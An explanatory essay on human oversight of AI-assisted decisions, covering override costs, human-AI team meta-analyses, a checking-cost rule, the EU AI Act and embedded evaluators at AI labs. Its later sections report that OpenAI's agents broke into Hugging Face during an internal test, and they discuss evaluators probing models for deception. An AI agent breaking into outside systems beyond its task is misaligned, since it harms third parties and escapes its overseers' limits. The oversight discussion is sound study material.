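Green also thinks oversight policies can do harm, because they make a poor algorithm look safe to adopt and shift the blame for its errors onto front-line staff. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), a US state court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so it has no use if it can only inform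 decisions that a judge would have reached anyway.

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review the case. A firm could do something similar by testing its reviewers along with its software. Green's evidence comes largely from public officials and from before the spread of generative AI. Not all of it is negative; he cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

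### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

| People using AI, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
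|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helped people, but on average a firm would have done better by using people or AI alone, whichever was stronger. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a difference of −0.35 means that people and AI together beat the stronger one alone about 40% of the time.

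The second row has some limitations. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 review included a test of AI alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A firm also often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its software would perform better.

The averages also hide a large difference. In the 2024 review, the combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One set of experiments found both patterns using the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to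 trust the AI.

Arithmetic makes it harder still to improve on accurate software. Suppose Tarn's software answers yes-or-no questions about suppliers and is right 90 times in 100. A reviewer who catches six of the ten mistakes improves the result only if she wrongly overturns fewer than six of the 90 correct answers. In general, if the software is right a share *a* of the time, and she overturns a share *c* of its mistakes and a share *f* of its correct answers, review helps only if

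*c*(1 − *a*) > *fa*

If the software is right 99% of the time and a reviewer catches 60% of its mistakes, her review will make the results less accurate overall if she overturns more than about one in 165 correct answers.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's advice. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task, too few to show a clear benefit. In the 2026 review, combinations that divided the work did better, although Vaccaro and colleagues call such comparisons exploratory. For Tarn, this suggests that the purchasing manager should spend more of her time phoning suppliers, which the software can't do, and less second-guessing how the software weighs unpaid bills.

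### Judging before looking

A reviewer who sees the software's answer first may never know what she would have thought without it. Tarn could ask its purchasing manager to write down her own estimate of a supplier's risk before she sees the software's score. She would then have to read the supplier's file, and Tarn could compare her written estimate with the score.

There is little evidence that judging before seeing the AI's answer improves the decision itself. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues recommend it as a safeguard in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), but in their experiment it did not stop the AI from doing more harm than good. They asked 200 people online whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could change their initial judgement after seeing an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time because the researchers had tampered with the AI's inputs. On average,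 people switched from a wrong answer to a right one on 0.6 of the 12 cars, and from right to wrong on 1.0. Judging first may still have reduced the harm, but the experiment could not test this because it had no group that saw the AI's answer first.

The record may be worth more than the effect on any one decision. Suppose that over several years the manager and the software disagree about 50 suppliers. She is right about 14 of the 20 in countries where the software has little data, but about only six of the other 30.

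| Whose judgement Tarn follows | Right, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Always the manager's | 20 |
| Always the software's | 30 |
| The manager's where data are scarce, the software's elsewhere | 38 |

Tarn can discover this split only if it has both judgements in writing. Next year's result will probably be a little worse than 38, because Tarn chose the split after seeing which one did best.

The buyers' errors would also stay more independent if all ten of Tarn's buyers wrote down their estimates before any of them consulted the model.

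The main drawback is time, since ten minutes on each of 200 suppliers comes to about 33 hours a year. Tarn could save most of that by asking for a prior judgement only on a random sample of suppliers and on the few whose failure would stop production.

### Having to give reasons

People may think harder about a decision if they expect to explain it. A University of Bath press release describes a study by Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues of practical wisdom, the judgement managers develop through experience. The researchers argue that managers under time pressure will use generative AI as a shortcut and gradually lose this judgement. They also argue that managers who know they must justify their decisions are more likely to use AI to test their own reasoning, and will have to fill gaps themselves because AI's explanations are often poor. This is a reason to try accountability, but the model is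 theoretical and the release reports no data showing that it works.

The car experiment offers some indirect support, because people who held the AI more responsible for the outcome switched more often from a right choice to a wrong one. But the researchers asked about responsibility after the task, so some people may have followed the AI and then decided it was responsible.

Holding managers accountable only for results rewards luck. Tarn could instead ask them for their reasons before anyone knows the outcome, whether they accept the score or reject it. If only rejecting a score requires a written reason, accepting it becomes the easier option.

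A written justification might take half an hour, and a language model can produce a persuasive one in seconds. Answers to a few questions in person would be harder to fake. Tarn should also ask the director who bought the software to justify that choice. Otherwise, the purchasing manager will take the blame for a system she didn't choose, which is one of Green's objections to oversight.

### Explanations that persuade

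Many systems explain their answers so that users can spot mistakes. In the car experiment, the researchers randomly chose about half the participants to see which features of a car had raised or lowered the AI's estimate. Those participants found the AI somewhat more transparent.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency has two opposing effects. In their statistical model, people who found the AI more transparent were less likely to switch from right to wrong, after accounting for trust and responsibility (−0.26 on the study's scale). But they also trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible, and both were linked to more of these harmful switches (+0.43 together). Overall, greater transparency was associated with more over-reliance (+0.17), and also with more helpful switches, to almost exactly the same extent.

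This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not how transparent people found the AI. Someone inclined to trust software may both call it transparent and follow its advice. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more reliable. The published correlations imply that people who saw explanations made only about 0.3 more harmful switches per 12 cars, a difference that chance could easily produce.

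Other evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. The 2024 review found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI did together, while the 2026 review linked them to larger gains over people working alone. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in recommendations, even wrong ones.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that some explanations are much easier to check than others. If Tarn's screen shows that Brill's score rose because of an unpaid bill for €12,000, the purchasing manager can phone Brill and learn that it is disputing the bill. If the screen shows only that "financial health" contributed 40% of the score, she has nothing to check and may simply feel reassured. An explanation also covers only what the model contains, so even an excellent one would leave out the metal plant.

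### Protecting people who override

A reviewer needs to be able to overrule the software without being penalised. Without the €400 penalty in the earlier example, the manager would overrule the software once she was more than 50% sure it was wrong, instead of 70%. The case for protecting reviewers relies mainly on this reasoning and on experiments with penalties, which don't show how well such protection would work in a firm.

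Protection also covers bad overrides, which were common among the bail judges described earlier. Tarn could therefore protect each override made in good faith but review them as a group. If 13 of the manager's 20 overrides were right, her overrides are improving decisions. If only five were, Tarn should find out what is misleading her, and perhaps restrict her overrides to cases where she has information that the software lacks.

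A quota for overrides would be a mistake. If software is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a firm expects ten overrides in those 100 cases, at least five of the overrides must be wrong. Green describes official guidance that treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But a low override rate can mean either that reviewers have stopped thinking or that the software is good. A firm can tell which by planting a few errors for reviewers to find.

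### Practising without the software

To keep its purchasing manager in practice, Tarn could give her 20 supplier files a year with the score hidden, let her investigate, and then show her the score and eventually the outcome.

An earlier example gives a rough idea of what this exercise might be worth. Tarn has about ten supplier problems a year, and if the manager gets out of practice, one more of them goes undetected. Catching a problem early saves €10,000. If each practice file takes €50 of her time, 20 files cost €1,000, so the exercise pays for itself if it prevents more than a tenth of the loss of skill.

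It is uncertain whether it would do so. The Polish doctors described earlier already worked without AI on some days, so if AI did cause their decline, time without the software is not enough by itself. It might still work for Tarn's manager because she would get feedback on what she had missed, whereas a doctor who misses a growth on an ordinary day usually doesn't find out. Nobody has tested this in purchasing.

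### Complaints that a dashboard can't close

Customers and front-line staff often notice a failure before monitoring detects it, as happened at Anthropic and Commonwealth Bank. Their reports are useful because they don't depend on the measure that may be wrong.

Complaints lose their value as a check on a measure if that same measure decides how they are handled. Suppose a shop tells Tarn that its kettles are switching off too early, and a support worker closes the complaint because the dashboard shows a normal return rate. The worker has then used the dashboard to dismiss the only evidence that it might be wrong. Tarn could instead require someone to examine the kettle, or at least phone the shop, before closing the complaint. That person's bonus should not depend on the return rate.

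A large firm can't investigate everything, but it can read a random sample. Suppose it gets 10,000 complaints a week and a new fault causes 5% of them. Someone who reads 50 at random has a 92% chance of seeing at least one about the fault and a 72% chance of seeing at least two. Reading them takes about four hours at five minutes each. Two similar complaints prove little, but the firm can then search the other 9,950 for more like them.

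Complaints come only from people who know that something went wrong and have time to say so. Green raises this objection to laws that let people ask for a human review after an automated decision has harmed them. Tarn's rejected suppliers may never learn that a score was the reason, so Tarn has to look for mistaken rejections itself.

### How much checking a decision needs

Tarn can't use all of these practices on every decision. How much to check depends on the stakes, on how easily it can reverse the decision, and on how soon an error would show. A simple rule combines them. A check is worth paying for if it costs less than

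*q* × *s* × (*ht* + *R*)

where *q* is the chance that the decision is wrong and *s* is the chance that the check would catch the error and stop the decision. The loss per month while the error continues is *h*, the number of months until the firm notices and acts is *t*, and *R* is the cost of undoing the decision, including any damage it can't undo. The cost of the check should include any delay and the good decisions it would wrongly stop.

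A firm will have to guess most of these numbers, and its guess for *q* shouldn't come from the model it is checking. The rule is still useful because decisions often differ so much that rough guesses will do. For example, Tarn might face two decisions. In a *price test*, it would sell its kettle at €42 in a few shops for a month. In a *plant closure*, it would follow a simulation's advice to shut a second factory and save €300,000 a year. We assume that each decision has a 10% chance of being wrong and that a check would catch half of the errors.

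| | Price test | Plant closure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per month if wrong | €2,500 | €20,000 |
| Months until Tarn notices and acts | 1 | 18 |
| Cost of undoing it | €500 | €1,500,000 |
| Total loss if wrong | €3,000 | €1,860,000 |
| Most that a check is worth | €150 | €93,000 |

The price test needs very little review. If the shops sell 500 kettles a month and half the buyers refuse the new price, Tarn loses about €2,500 and restores the old one. The €150 would be best spent on checking that the shops display the right price and record sales correctly, because the test itself checks the simulated customers against real ones.

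The plant closure justifies almost all the checks in this section. Tarn could ask the plant's managers and an outside engineer for their own estimates before they see the simulation, hold a premortem, and have the responsible director explain the decision to the board. If these checks take two months, Tarn loses up to €50,000 in savings, which leaves €43,000 to spend on the checks themselves.

Tarn could also make the closure easier to reverse. Suppose keeping the machines for a year costs €30,000 and reduces the cost of reopening from €1,500,000 to €500,000. With a 10% chance of error, that saves €100,000 on average. The value of a check would fall from €93,000 to €43,000, because an error would be less expensive.

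### Releasing an AI model

The same rule works badly for releasing an AI model, although it shows why the decision needs so much checking. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did within days with its GPT-4o update, but it can't take back advice that users have already followed. If it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can't recall the copies. Some faults may stay hidden for long. Much of the harm may also fall on other people, so a developer that counts only its own losses will check too little.

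Testing that starts at release may also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks can arise while a company is using a model internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. According to Apollo Research, testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research tests AI models and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

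A developer should begin checks during training and release the model to a small group first, to limit the monthly loss and make the release easier to reverse. People who don't gain from the release should do some of the checking. Laws and outside evaluators are two ways to involve them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Article 14, which deals mainly with design, requires providers (those that develop a system or sell it under their own name) to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

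Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and make sure any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

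The high-risk uses include hiring, dismissal, marking exams, assessing a person's creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. The list also includes uses in policing, migration, courts and critical infrastructure, and the Act covers AI in certain regulated products too. Most strategic business decisions fall outside this list. Tarn can simulate its customers, set its prices and rank its suppliers without either article applying. Its score for Brill isn't a credit assessment in the Act's sense, because Brill is a company, not a person. The list covers software that selects which workers to dismiss, but not a simulation that recommends closing a plant.

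These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14's approach to automation bias may achieve little by itself. Green, writing when the Act was still a proposal, cites research showing that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Article 26 looks more promising because it requires deployers to give reviewers authority and support, which a reviewer needs to overrule a system her boss prefers. Neither article requires deployers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, so a firm that wants to know whether its oversight works will have to do that on its own initiative.

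### Evaluators inside AI laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside an AI lab with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". Later that month, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to use external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the arrangement is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and publish.

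Anthropic was the first to act. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. But a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

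An earlier project gives some idea of what outside evaluators can learn when they have access to a company's data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outside checks are much more useful when evaluators can publicly disagree with the company.

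Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removal makes the work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. He also said the project had begun well before the September commitment and was separate from it.

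OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, depending on the evaluation. Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

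Critics say this falls short of employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work, but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

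Evaluators also depend on staff who feel safe talking to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but one of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

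Evaluators can also rely too heavily on AI. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One researcher said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.
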